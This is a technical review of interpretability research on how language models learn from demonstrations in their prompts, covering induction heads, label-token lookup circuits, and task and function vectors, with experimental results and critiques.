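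In their first experiment, the prompt was 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. The researchers averaged the predictions over 5,000 different orders to cancel out associations between words. Most of the models gave a higher probability to the word that had followed the repeated one than to other words in the list, but the effect was small. The instruction-tuned Mistral model gave that word a probability of about 0.04. Removing 100 induction heads reduced this to 0.014, while removing 100 random heads increased it to 0.069. Llama showed almost no preference even before any heads were removed. A single repeated word may be too weak a sign that the whole list is about to repeat.

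The second experiment made the task clear through demonstrations. Each prompt contained lists of 14 letters with an exact copy after each one, and ended with a new list for the model to copy. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably. The table gives the probability that the model, having recalled one letter, next recalls the letter that followed it in the list:

| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
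|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Fifty heads are about 5% of the 1,024 in Llama. In the instruction-tuned models, the contrast with random heads is strong evidence that exact recall depends on the heads with high induction scores. The results are less clear for the base Llama model, where removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads (recall of 0.46 against 0.54). Removing 100 random heads also badly damaged recall in every model. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, recall fell to 0.00, compared with 0.25 after removing 100 induction heads.

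The ranking may also separate induction heads from other heads less sharply than the label suggests. In the base Llama model, the average induction score was 0.34 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so many heads outside the top 50 had similar scores. Induction heads should matter most for reciting a list, because every answer is a literal copy. Bajaj and colleagues did not test tasks whose answers are not already in the prompt.

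### Training a model to copy less

In the French example, the correct completion, "dog", appears nowhere in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, in contrast to extractive tasks, where the model only has to pick the answer out of the prompt. They asked whether a model can learn abstractive tasks if its training does little to encourage copying.

The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they left a token out of the training loss whenever that token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" stays in the input, but the model isn't rewarded for predicting it by copying. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. The researchers call the method Hapax, after the linguists'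 term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The method greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, while the Hapax model could do so 13.3% of the time. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference comes from which tokens were ignored. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention on the token that induction would select. Only one head did so in the Hapax model, which also did not show the sudden change early in training.

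The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each. In some of these tasks the same few labels recur, so a model can sometimes find the answer in another demonstration. They therefore repeated the test without any demonstrations that shared the query's answer. The table shows the average accuracy for some of the groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax model, answer excluded |
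|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model's overall advantage in the second test is partly due to the test's design. In a task with only two labels, excluding the right answer means that every demonstration has the wrong one, which misleads a model that tends to copy. The linguistic and translation tasks are more informative because excluding the answer made almost no difference there. The Hapax model did better than the ordinary one on both, although neither was good at translation. The two models acquired their abstractive abilities at about the same time in training.

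The score in which Olsson and colleagues saw a sudden jump seems to have measured mainly the growth of copying, which is not the same as the ability to learn a task from demonstrations. Measured on all tokens, the score got worse during the Hapax model's training, even as the model learned to do abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues also computed the score only at positions where copying an earlier pair could not give the right token, and there even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump.

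The experiment does not prove that induction heads are useless for abstractive tasks, because the Hapax model could still copy to some extent. At the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's. A stricter version, which also left out pairs that were merely similar to earlier ones, cut this accuracy by 89% but excluded more than half of all tokens from the loss. With the answer excluded from the demonstrations, this version still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly, compared with only 7 of 24 in the standard test.

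Some matching may arise even without any reward for copying. The researchers took the output of layer 4 from a partly trained model, which contained information about previous tokens, and patched it into a model with random weights. The highest matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That score is still far below a trained induction head's, but the increase suggests that some heads happen to start with a slight tendency to match.

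Function vector heads, another kind of head, still developed in the Hapax model and remained important for abstractive tasks. The main results come from one training run per method, but two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Training a model to copy more

If induction heads drive in-context learning, practice in copying should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing artificial snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the texts on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or used both orders. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and gave every version the same amount of computation.

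In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers lower and slightly increased their number. But at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks in induction activity. Sabry and Belz's summary that the snippets reliably increase induction activity therefore holds only for the smaller models.

Few-shot ability did not improve in step. On 19 simple tasks with ten demonstrations, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the average accuracy was:

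| Parameters | Natural text only | With forward-copy snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% |

The largest models differed even on tasks that require copying. The model trained on natural text was right 69.4% of the time when asked for the first of three items, while the one trained with snippets was right 52.4% of the time. Their scores on standard benchmarks were almost equal, at 24.2% and 23.9%.

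Sabry and Belz then removed the head with the highest induction score from each layer. In the largest model trained on natural text, accuracy on the 19 tasks fell by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the version trained with forward-copy snippets, it fell by 14.5%, compared with 2.6%. They conclude that training on natural text concentrates useful work in a few induction heads, while the snippets create more redundant ones. The difference between the two models is modest, because accuracy fell by about 3.9 percentage points in the first and 2.2 in the second.

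Because the amount of computation was fixed, the snippets also replaced some natural text, which may have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to induction heads. Random tokens are a poor imitation of natural repetition, where knowing when to copy matters as much as being able to copy. For example, a model that copies whenever it can will predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" even when the text is about to introduce Mrs Potter.

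## How language models store and look up labels

Suppose a prompt labels "The film wasted two hours of my life" as "bar" and "I laughed from start to finish" as "foo", and then asks for the label of "I wanted my money back". The labels are arbitrary, so the answer, "bar", has to come from the demonstrations. Literal copying can't determine which label fits. If an arrow precedes each label, an induction head at the last arrow finds every earlier arrow and therefore every label. The model also needs a record of the kind of sentence that each label followed. Several experiments suggest that it keeps this record at the label tokens.

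### Label tokens as collecting points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, traced how information flows through GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on four tasks, including sorting film reviews and news articles. To estimate how much the loss depends on each attention connection, they multiplied its attention weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In the lower layers, the strongest connections ran from the text of a demonstration to its label. In the upper layers, they ran from the labels to the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

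The researchers then intervened on GPT2-XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. When they blocked attention from the labels to earlier text in the first five layers, the predictions changed considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen other words instead of the labels, made little difference. Their evidence for the upper layers is a correlation. The attention from the last token to each label predicts the model's answer with a score of almost 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

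They also tested whether activations at the labels could replace the demonstrations. The model could read stored activations from a few chosen positions, but not the rest of the demonstrations:

| What remained of the demonstrations | Accuracy, GPT2-XL | Accuracy, GPT-J | Answers unchanged, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Activations at labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% | 89.1% |
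| Activations at random other words and formatting | 40.0% | 31.5% | 49.0% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% | 71.1% |
| Only the text of labels and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% | 53.5% |

The activations at the labels preserved far more of GPT-J's answers than the label words alone did, so they must contain information about the sentences. Other positions must contain some of this information too, since the best random choice of positions came close to the labels in accuracy. The formatting, such as "Review:", was also necessary, because without it the model tended to predict common words instead of labels.

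Neither model was good at these tasks, and with arbitrary labels both were close to guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the blocking and attention tests on LLaMA-33B, using "A" and "B" as labels for film reviews. This model was right 83% of the time with eight demonstrations per class, and the tests showed the same pattern as before.

### Three steps and the evidence for each

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, divide the process into three steps:

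1. The model encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, such as a colon.
2. It merges this encoding into the label token.
3. At the last token, it finds the labels whose merged encoding resembles the encoding of the query, and copies them.

The evidence for these steps comes mainly from similarity measures and probes on Llama 3 70B. For the first step, the researchers checked whether sentences that are close together in a separate sentence-encoding model are also close together in Llama's activations. The two agreed most at the token before the label, and the agreement grew over roughly the first 28 of the 80 layers. The researchers also used a simple probe that assigns each activation to the class with the nearest average. At layer 34, the probe was right 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own answers. This comparison favours the probe because it learned from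 256 labelled examples, while the prompt contained four.

For the second step, activations at the label became more similar to those at the preceding token soon after the encoding was complete. Many heads attended from the label to that token, and they did so just as much when the label was wrong. The same copying happened at ordinary words, so it appears to be a general feature of the model. For the third step, more than half of the heads that attended strongly from the last token to the labels did not favour the correct label.

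None of this shows that the model uses the encodings. To test that, Cho and colleagues removed attention connections from all layers of Llama 3 8B, which was right 68.6% of the time with four demonstrations:

| Connection removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Same number of random connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query text to the last token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
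| Token before the label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the last token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

The first step has strong support. Leaving out the demonstrations lowered performance by 17.9 points, and cutting the demonstration text off from the token before the label lowered it even more, so the damaged demonstrations probably mislead the model.

The evidence partly supports the third step. Demonstrations added 17.9 points, and about 8 of those remained when the last token could not read the labels directly. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) similarly found that collecting information from the demonstrations explains only part of Gemma-2 2B's performance. Links between demonstrations may explain some of the rest.

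The second step has the weakest support, since cutting its connection lowered performance by only 3.4 points. This ablation does not fully support Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the three steps together are the dominant mechanism.

*Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for the lookup. The researchers gave Mistral-7B film reviews with arbitrary labels and found that about 5% of its attention heads had a clear effect on the answer. These heads attended mainly to the labels that fitted the query. When the researchers swapped the attention paid to the two labels in 20 of the heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 11%, while a random swap left it at 99%. The model now usually gave the opposite label, as expected if these heads select the answer. If the swap had only removed information, the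 model would still have been right about half the time.

### A value and a key at each label token

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) trace the whole path from demonstrations to answer in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters each. Their prompts contain up to twelve short demonstrations, usually from two classes, with arbitrary labels. They measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the other.

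In their account, a label token stores both the label itself, which they call the value, and the class of the sentence before it, which they call the key. The names come from attention, where keys determine where a head reads and values determine what it copies.

Gao and Gao separated the two by patching. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which changed Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. They then ran the original prompt, but replaced the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 with those from the swapped prompt. This reproduced 86% of the change. In the eight heads that looked up labels most selectively, patching the values changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys changed it by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction.

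A second test kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so "foo" might follow a complaint instead of a compliment. The margin fell by 2.87 nats. This time the keys of the same eight heads accounted for −0.55 and the values for +0.10. Patching the label tokens throughout layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35. The paper's text attributes this figure to the keys alone, but its table of effects lists keys and values together. A different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08, so the margin depends on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its wording.

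These tests are informative because they patch only some layers, or only the keys or only the values. Patching both keys and values at every layer reproduces the label swap exactly, but it would do so even in an untrained transformer, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens.

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen write the key. At each label token, they attend to the words of the preceding sentence and add a vector that represents its class. If Llama 3 8B works the same way, this would explain why the second cut by Cho and colleagues had so little effect, because it blocked only the token before the label and the label could still attend to the sentence. None of the twenty heads accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads.

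Some classes never become keys. The models could not learn labels that depended on word parity or on the third letter of a word, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Gao and Gao found no linear representation of these features at the last token. When they added a class vector by hand at both the matching label tokens and the query, accuracy on the parity task rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of the two places had almost no effect. The lookup can thus work with a class that the model fails to compute, as long as the class vector is present at both the label tokens and the query.

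### Matching the query to the keys

The last token also needs the class of the query. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for 40% of the change when the query switches to the other class. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then compare the query's class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match. They resemble induction heads, but they match on a class instead of a token.

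Because a reader's attention weights come from a softmax, a simple formula gives the share of attention that should go to the matching labels:

m = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + C).

Here N is the number of demonstrations, and n is how many of them are from the query's class. A matching label has eᴸ times the weight of a non-matching one, and C is the combined weight of all other positions.

Suppose eᴸ = 20 and C = 34. With twelve demonstrations from two classes, six labels match, so m = 120/(120 + 6 + 34) = 0.75. With six classes, only two match, so m = 40/(40 + 10 + 34) = 0.48. These values of m are realistic, since Qwen's most selective readers gave the matching labels 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention with two classes and about 0.45 with six.

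Gao and Gao fitted the constants separately for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula was then accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a fairly easy test, because what amount to two constants per head were fitted to only four conditions (two, three, four and six classes). In a harder test, they used the same constants to make predictions for prompts with a single demonstration per class, and the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

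The prediction failed on longer prompts. With eighteen demonstrations, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the limit Gao and Gao set in advance. For more than nine heads in ten, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels. It implies that this attention grows with the number of matching labels, but in the models it hardly grew. One reader gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, where the formula would give about 0.25. The matching labels seem to share a fixed amount of each head's attention, and nobody has explained why.

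### A repeated label opens the lookup

The lookup depends strongly on labels being repeated in the prompt. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The lookup still works for a label that occurs only once if other labels in the prompt are repeated.

A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend somewhere. The readers use the first position of the prompt for this. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. One reader in layer 29 put 91% of its attention on the first position when every label in the prompt was different, compared with 21% when the labels repeated.

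Repeated labels change the readers' behaviour through a chain of heads. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect that a label token has occurred before. Heads in layers 20 to 23 average this signal over the label tokens and write the result at the last token, as a single direction in the residual stream. This direction lowers the score that the readers give to the first position. When Gao and Gao added it to a prompt without repeated labels, one reader's score for the first position fell by 3.25 nats relative to its score for a matching label, making the first position's relative weight about 26 times smaller.

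Ablating the sixteen detecting heads removed only about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and the source of the rest is unknown. The signal's route to the answer is also only partly known. With the detecting heads ablated, adding the signal to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 0.58 nats. Deleting the signal from the queries of twenty readers reduced this gain only to 0.43 nats, so about a quarter of the effect passes through these readers' queries, or about a third when the signal is twice as strong.

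### Why so many heads, and why some work against the answer

Removing twenty readers lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, about as much as the whole margin on prompts with twelve demonstrations (0.68). Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) also found that no single head was indispensable to the influence of demonstrated labels in Pythia-1B, although four heads together accounted for most of the effect.

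Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers by their limited strength. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a large margin requires many of them. But limited strength is only part of the explanation. On prompts with rare words as labels, removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Making the other three four times as strong recovered only about half of that, so the seventeen must have supplied something that the three lack.

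The readers also favour recent labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first demonstration and the last. In Qwen, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract this by making the latest label less likely. Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But without the brakes, the model tended to answer with whichever label came last. The brakes correct this bias imperfectly, since reordering the demonstrations changed the intact model's margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

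### How much of the answer the named heads retain

To test whether the heads they had identified were enough, Gao and Gao kept these heads' output at the last token and replaced the output of every other head there. The model still processed the label tokens normally, so this tests the lookup, not how the model writes the keys.

The result depended heavily on what Gao and Gao used to replace the other heads' outputs. When they used averages over ordinary text, the margin was negative whether they kept only the identified heads, only random heads, or no heads at all. These averages were so far from the heads' normal outputs on such prompts that they disrupted the later layers in every case. Gao and Gao therefore used averages over similar prompts, or outputs from another prompt of the same kind.

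In their first version of this test, the replacement often came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of invented labels, so it contained useful information about the right answer. This flaw made a set of 79 heads seem to exceed the full model's margin by 0.49 nats. After the correction, the set fell short by 0.28 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer averages to zeros, but researchers still have to choose which prompts to average over, and that choice matters.

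With outputs from properly matched prompts, the margins were:

| Heads kept at the last token | Rare words as labels | "foo" and "bar" as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 189 identified heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 79 heads retain 59% of the margin in the first case and 49% in the second, which Gao and Gao summarise as about 60% for both. The larger set, which adds 110 heads they found in experiments with meaningful labels, more than doubles the margin. They conclude that this set is complete in the layers where the lookup takes place, because removing the remaining heads there does no harm. But the set doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because the omitted heads evidently hold the margin down. An explanation of the model's confidence has to include them.

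### Comparing the three models

Gao and Gao count a step as confirmed in another model if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction and the control has no effect. They don't require the effects to be the same size, and the sizes differ by up to a factor of three.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, and heads per layer | 36, 32 | 36, 16 | 28, 24 |
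| Change in margin when the labels swap | −7.18 | −5.55 | −4.92 |
| Share of a class change carried by twenty readers | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect that bypasses the last layers | 36% | 37% | All |
| Heads that encode the class of the query | Two carry 40% | Spread over many | Spread over many |
| Change in margin without 24 brakes | +1.39 | Not reported | +1.90 |

The results for all three models fit the same general scheme. In Llama, for example, patching the label tokens after a sentence swap had most of its effect in layers 7 to 20, as expected if the model writes the key in the middle layers. However, the patches that clearly separate keys from values were done mainly in Qwen, and most patches in the other two models replaced both together.

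Some of the agreement among the models was also inevitable. Gao and Gao point out that any transformer must put its attention somewhere when nothing matches, and that information at a label token can direct attention to that token only through its key. The models differ more in what training determines. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later heads and MLPs process most of what the readers collect, while in Llama the readers affect the output directly.

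The mechanism that triggers the lookup varies most between models. When no label repeated, Llama still answered with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the heads that detect repetition raised the margin by 0.90 nats, although the account predicts a drop. Gao and Gao therefore treat these heads' influence on the answer as established only in Qwen.

### Meaningful labels, model size and instruction tuning

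With labels such as "animal" and "food", a model can also answer from what the words mean. To separate the two influences, Gao and Gao ran each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped. Qwen3-4B had a margin of 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52, measures the influence of the words' meanings.

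They repeated this in Qwen3 models of four sizes. They also removed the heads in the upper half of each model one at a time and added up the effects of those that restrain the influence of word meaning:

| Margin in nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
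| Summed effect of brakes on word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that only large models follow demonstrations whose labels contradict their usual meaning. According to Gao and Gao, this ability needs no new component. All four models have readers, brakes and a signal for repeated labels, and the balance between the demonstrations and word meaning changes with size. They stress that the brakes on word meaning grow in step with the margin for exchanged labels. But the summed effect of the readers also grows with each increase in size, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats, and four models are too few to tell which of the two matters more.

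The same heads still matter after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Gao and Gao took the 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested them in the instruction-tuned version without searching for new ones. Both parts of the margin had grown about 2.5 times, to 7.30 nats for the demonstrations and 6.75 for word meaning. The 189 heads alone preserved 79% of the demonstration part, while a random set of heads preserved none.

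The evidence covers only short sentences, single-token labels, mostly two-class tasks, and models of up to 8 billion parameters. In these settings, Gao and Gao found no step that resembles gradient descent or fitting a rule. The experiments don't cover longer answers or tasks specified by instructions.

### Training the mechanism from scratch

Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand and confirmed that the parts they describe can produce the lookup and its dependence on repeated labels. To test whether training would produce the same solution, they trained four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three words that shared exactly one class, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt.

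The models learned the task abruptly, after 8,000 to 30,000 training steps, and reached margins of about 10 nats. Swapping the activations at the label tokens changed the answer by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read the labels. But in all six runs, the models answered equally well whether or not labels repeated, and had no signal that triggered the lookup.

In those runs, looking up a label was always the right strategy, so Gao and Gao changed the training data to make it work only when labels repeated. In prompts without repeats, the correct answer was a random label that none of the demonstrations had used. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four developed the missing signal. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 without. In two runs, pushing the activation towards the state for unrepeated labels reduced the margin from 9 nats to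 about 1, while a random push of the same size left it at 6 to 7. Pushing in the opposite direction turned on the lookup in one of these two runs, raising the margin without repeats from 2.3 to 8.0 nats. It partly turned on the lookup in a third run, raising that margin from 2.0 to 4.0. In the fourth run, neither push moved the margin more than about one nat further than a random push did.

This shows that a penalty for unhelpful lookups can produce such a signal, but not that ordinary text imposes this penalty on language models. Gao and Gao think it probably does, because labels that never repeat are weak evidence of a consistent pattern. The public training checkpoints of OLMo-2 loosely fit this idea. The 1-billion-parameter version could copy repeated labels at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. When no labels repeated, it began to withhold them only later, somewhere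 between 315 and 839 billion tokens. It never learned to match labels by class, but the 7-billion-parameter version had learned to do this by 630 billion tokens.

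## Where in its layers a language model recognises the task

With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", a language model has to look up the answer in the demonstrations. In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", the demonstrations only have to show that the task is to name capitals and not, say, languages, because the model probably learned in training that Lima is the capital of Peru. Once it has recognised the task, the model could in principle ignore the demonstrations. Several groups of researchers have estimated where in the network this happens, and their answers range from less than halfway up to about four fifths of the way, partly because they measure different things.

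### Moving a task into another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. The lower layers turn the demonstrations into a single vector, the task vector, and the upper layers apply it to the query. For capitals, their test works like this:

1. Run the model on some demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →".
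2. Save the activation at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Peru →" alone, and replace the activation at the arrow after layer L with the saved one.
4. Check whether the model answers "Lima".

The dummy query ensures that the vector contains nothing about Peru. The second prompt contains no demonstrations, so the vector is the upper layers' only source of information about the task.

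The researchers tried this on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks with one-token answers. They chose the best L for each model using separate prompts. The models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy. Without the vector, accuracy was only 10–20%.

In a harder test, the prompt contained demonstrations of a different task from the one the inserted vector represented. When the demonstrations mapped a letter to the next one in the alphabet, the model normally gave the next letter 92% of the time. After Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for capitalising a letter, it gave the capital letter 77% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The upper layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the output mostly matched the vector's task.

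### Building the vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with a similar method. They averaged the activation at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to the model's activation on a prompt without demonstrations. Doing this at layer 12 of GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that supply information about the task. They averaged each head's output at the last token over normal prompts for the task. Then they shuffled the labels in other prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the normal prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head evidently carried information about the task. They ranked the heads by this rise,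 averaged over many tasks, and kept the top 10 of 448 in GPT-J and the top 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v(t) = Σₕ āₕ(t).

Inserting it means adding it to the residual stream at the last token in a single layer. A task vector, by contrast, replaces the whole activation. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation into French, when the prompt contains only the query:

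| Model | Layer of insertion | Without the vector | With the function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Adding the average activation to GPT-J instead gave 9.5% on the same six tasks.

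The vector worked best in the early and middle layers, and its effect dropped sharply in the late ones, as we would expect if later layers have to combine it with the query. The vector for capitals is the same whether the query is Peru or Egypt, so the output stage can't read the right answer from the vector alone.

The selected heads attend mainly to the labels of the demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that the model forms the vector as a linear combination of the demonstrations.

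Induction heads also attend to these labels, so the two kinds of head are easy to confuse. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them by ablation in 12 language models and found that accuracy on tasks with demonstrations depends mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Some heads therefore score highly on both measures, and an experiment that removes "induction heads" may also remove function vector heads. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

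### Hiding the demonstrations from a given layer onwards

If the model has identified the task by a certain layer, the layers above it shouldn't need to attend to the demonstrations. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested this on translation between English and French. Their prompt contained five example translations marked only with "Q:" and "A:", so the format did not reveal the task. They let the lower layers attend to the whole prompt, but from layer ℓ onwards they set the attention scores for the examples to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They repeated the test for every ℓ and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with a reference translation.

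When the demonstrations disappeared in the low layers, the models did not translate. As ℓ moved up through the middle layers, translation quality rose steeply, sometimes by more than 20 points from one layer to the next, then levelled off well before the last layer. It levelled off around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and layers 15–20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In LLaMA 7B, it levelled off around layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French, although Sia and colleagues also give a range of 13–15 for this model. Instruction tuning made no noticeable difference to where LLaMA levelled off.

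The upper layers no longer use the examples, but they still use the sentence to be translated. The researchers tested this by hiding that sentence as well. The models then needed access to the examples and the sentence up to a much higher layer, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never fully recovered their normal quality.

In another test, the researchers switched off attention in one layer at a time. LLaMA's translations into French worsened most when they did this around layers 15–18, close to where its curve levelled off. GPT-Neo was most sensitive around layers 10–15, about ten layers before its curve levelled off. In GPT-Neo, most of the important attention may therefore happen many layers before the demonstrations stop being useful.

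The method shows the layer by which the model has gathered the information it needs. It doesn't show that the model stores the task in a single vector, because the information could be spread over all the words of the sentence.

Translation is also a favourable case, because the answer doesn't depend on any particular demonstration. Gao and Gao found that when the labels are arbitrary, Qwen3-4B still reads them in layers 21 to 29 of 36. Hiding the demonstrations from halfway up that model would probably stop it from retrieving the labels.

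### Measuring how well the layers separate tasks

Han and colleagues showed in experiments on sparse regression that later layers use information about the relevant entries. They also studied Llama 3.1 8B on two families of tasks, with inputs that look alike within each family. In one family, the model had to find the first word of a given type, such as a noun or verb, in a sentence. In the other, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR.

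Task decodability is the share of prompts whose task can be guessed correctly from the model's activations. The guess for each prompt is the most common task among the ten other prompts with the most similar activations at the token just before the answer. Decodability peaked at layer 15 of 32 for word types and layer 13 for binary arithmetic.

The researchers then patched these two layers. Replacing an activation with the average for the right task improved accuracy by up to about 14%. Replacing it with the average from prompts that had no consistent task reduced accuracy by up to about 15%. For tasks that the activations separated poorly, such as XOR, the improvement was only about 2% and the reduction about 6%. This shows that later layers use the activations. But the researchers chose the two layers by how well the task could be decoded from them and didn't compare them with others, so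 the patching isn't independent evidence that the task is clearest there.

They also trained part of the model further, or named the task in the prompt:

| Version | Decodability, word types | Accuracy, word types | Decodability, arithmetic | Accuracy, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers trained further | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers trained further | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
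| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode the task and that improving this encoding helps more than improving the later layers. The table only partly supports this. Training the last ten layers could not have changed decodability, which the researchers measured in an earlier layer, yet accuracy on arithmetic rose by 40 points. Later layers can therefore learn to do much better even when decodability in the earlier layer is low.

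In the last row, by contrast, naming the task made word types almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy only to 34.4%. Han and colleagues interpret this row cautiously because the decodability may partly reflect the added words. Still, if a model fails even when its prompt names the task, something other than identifying the task must be causing the failure.

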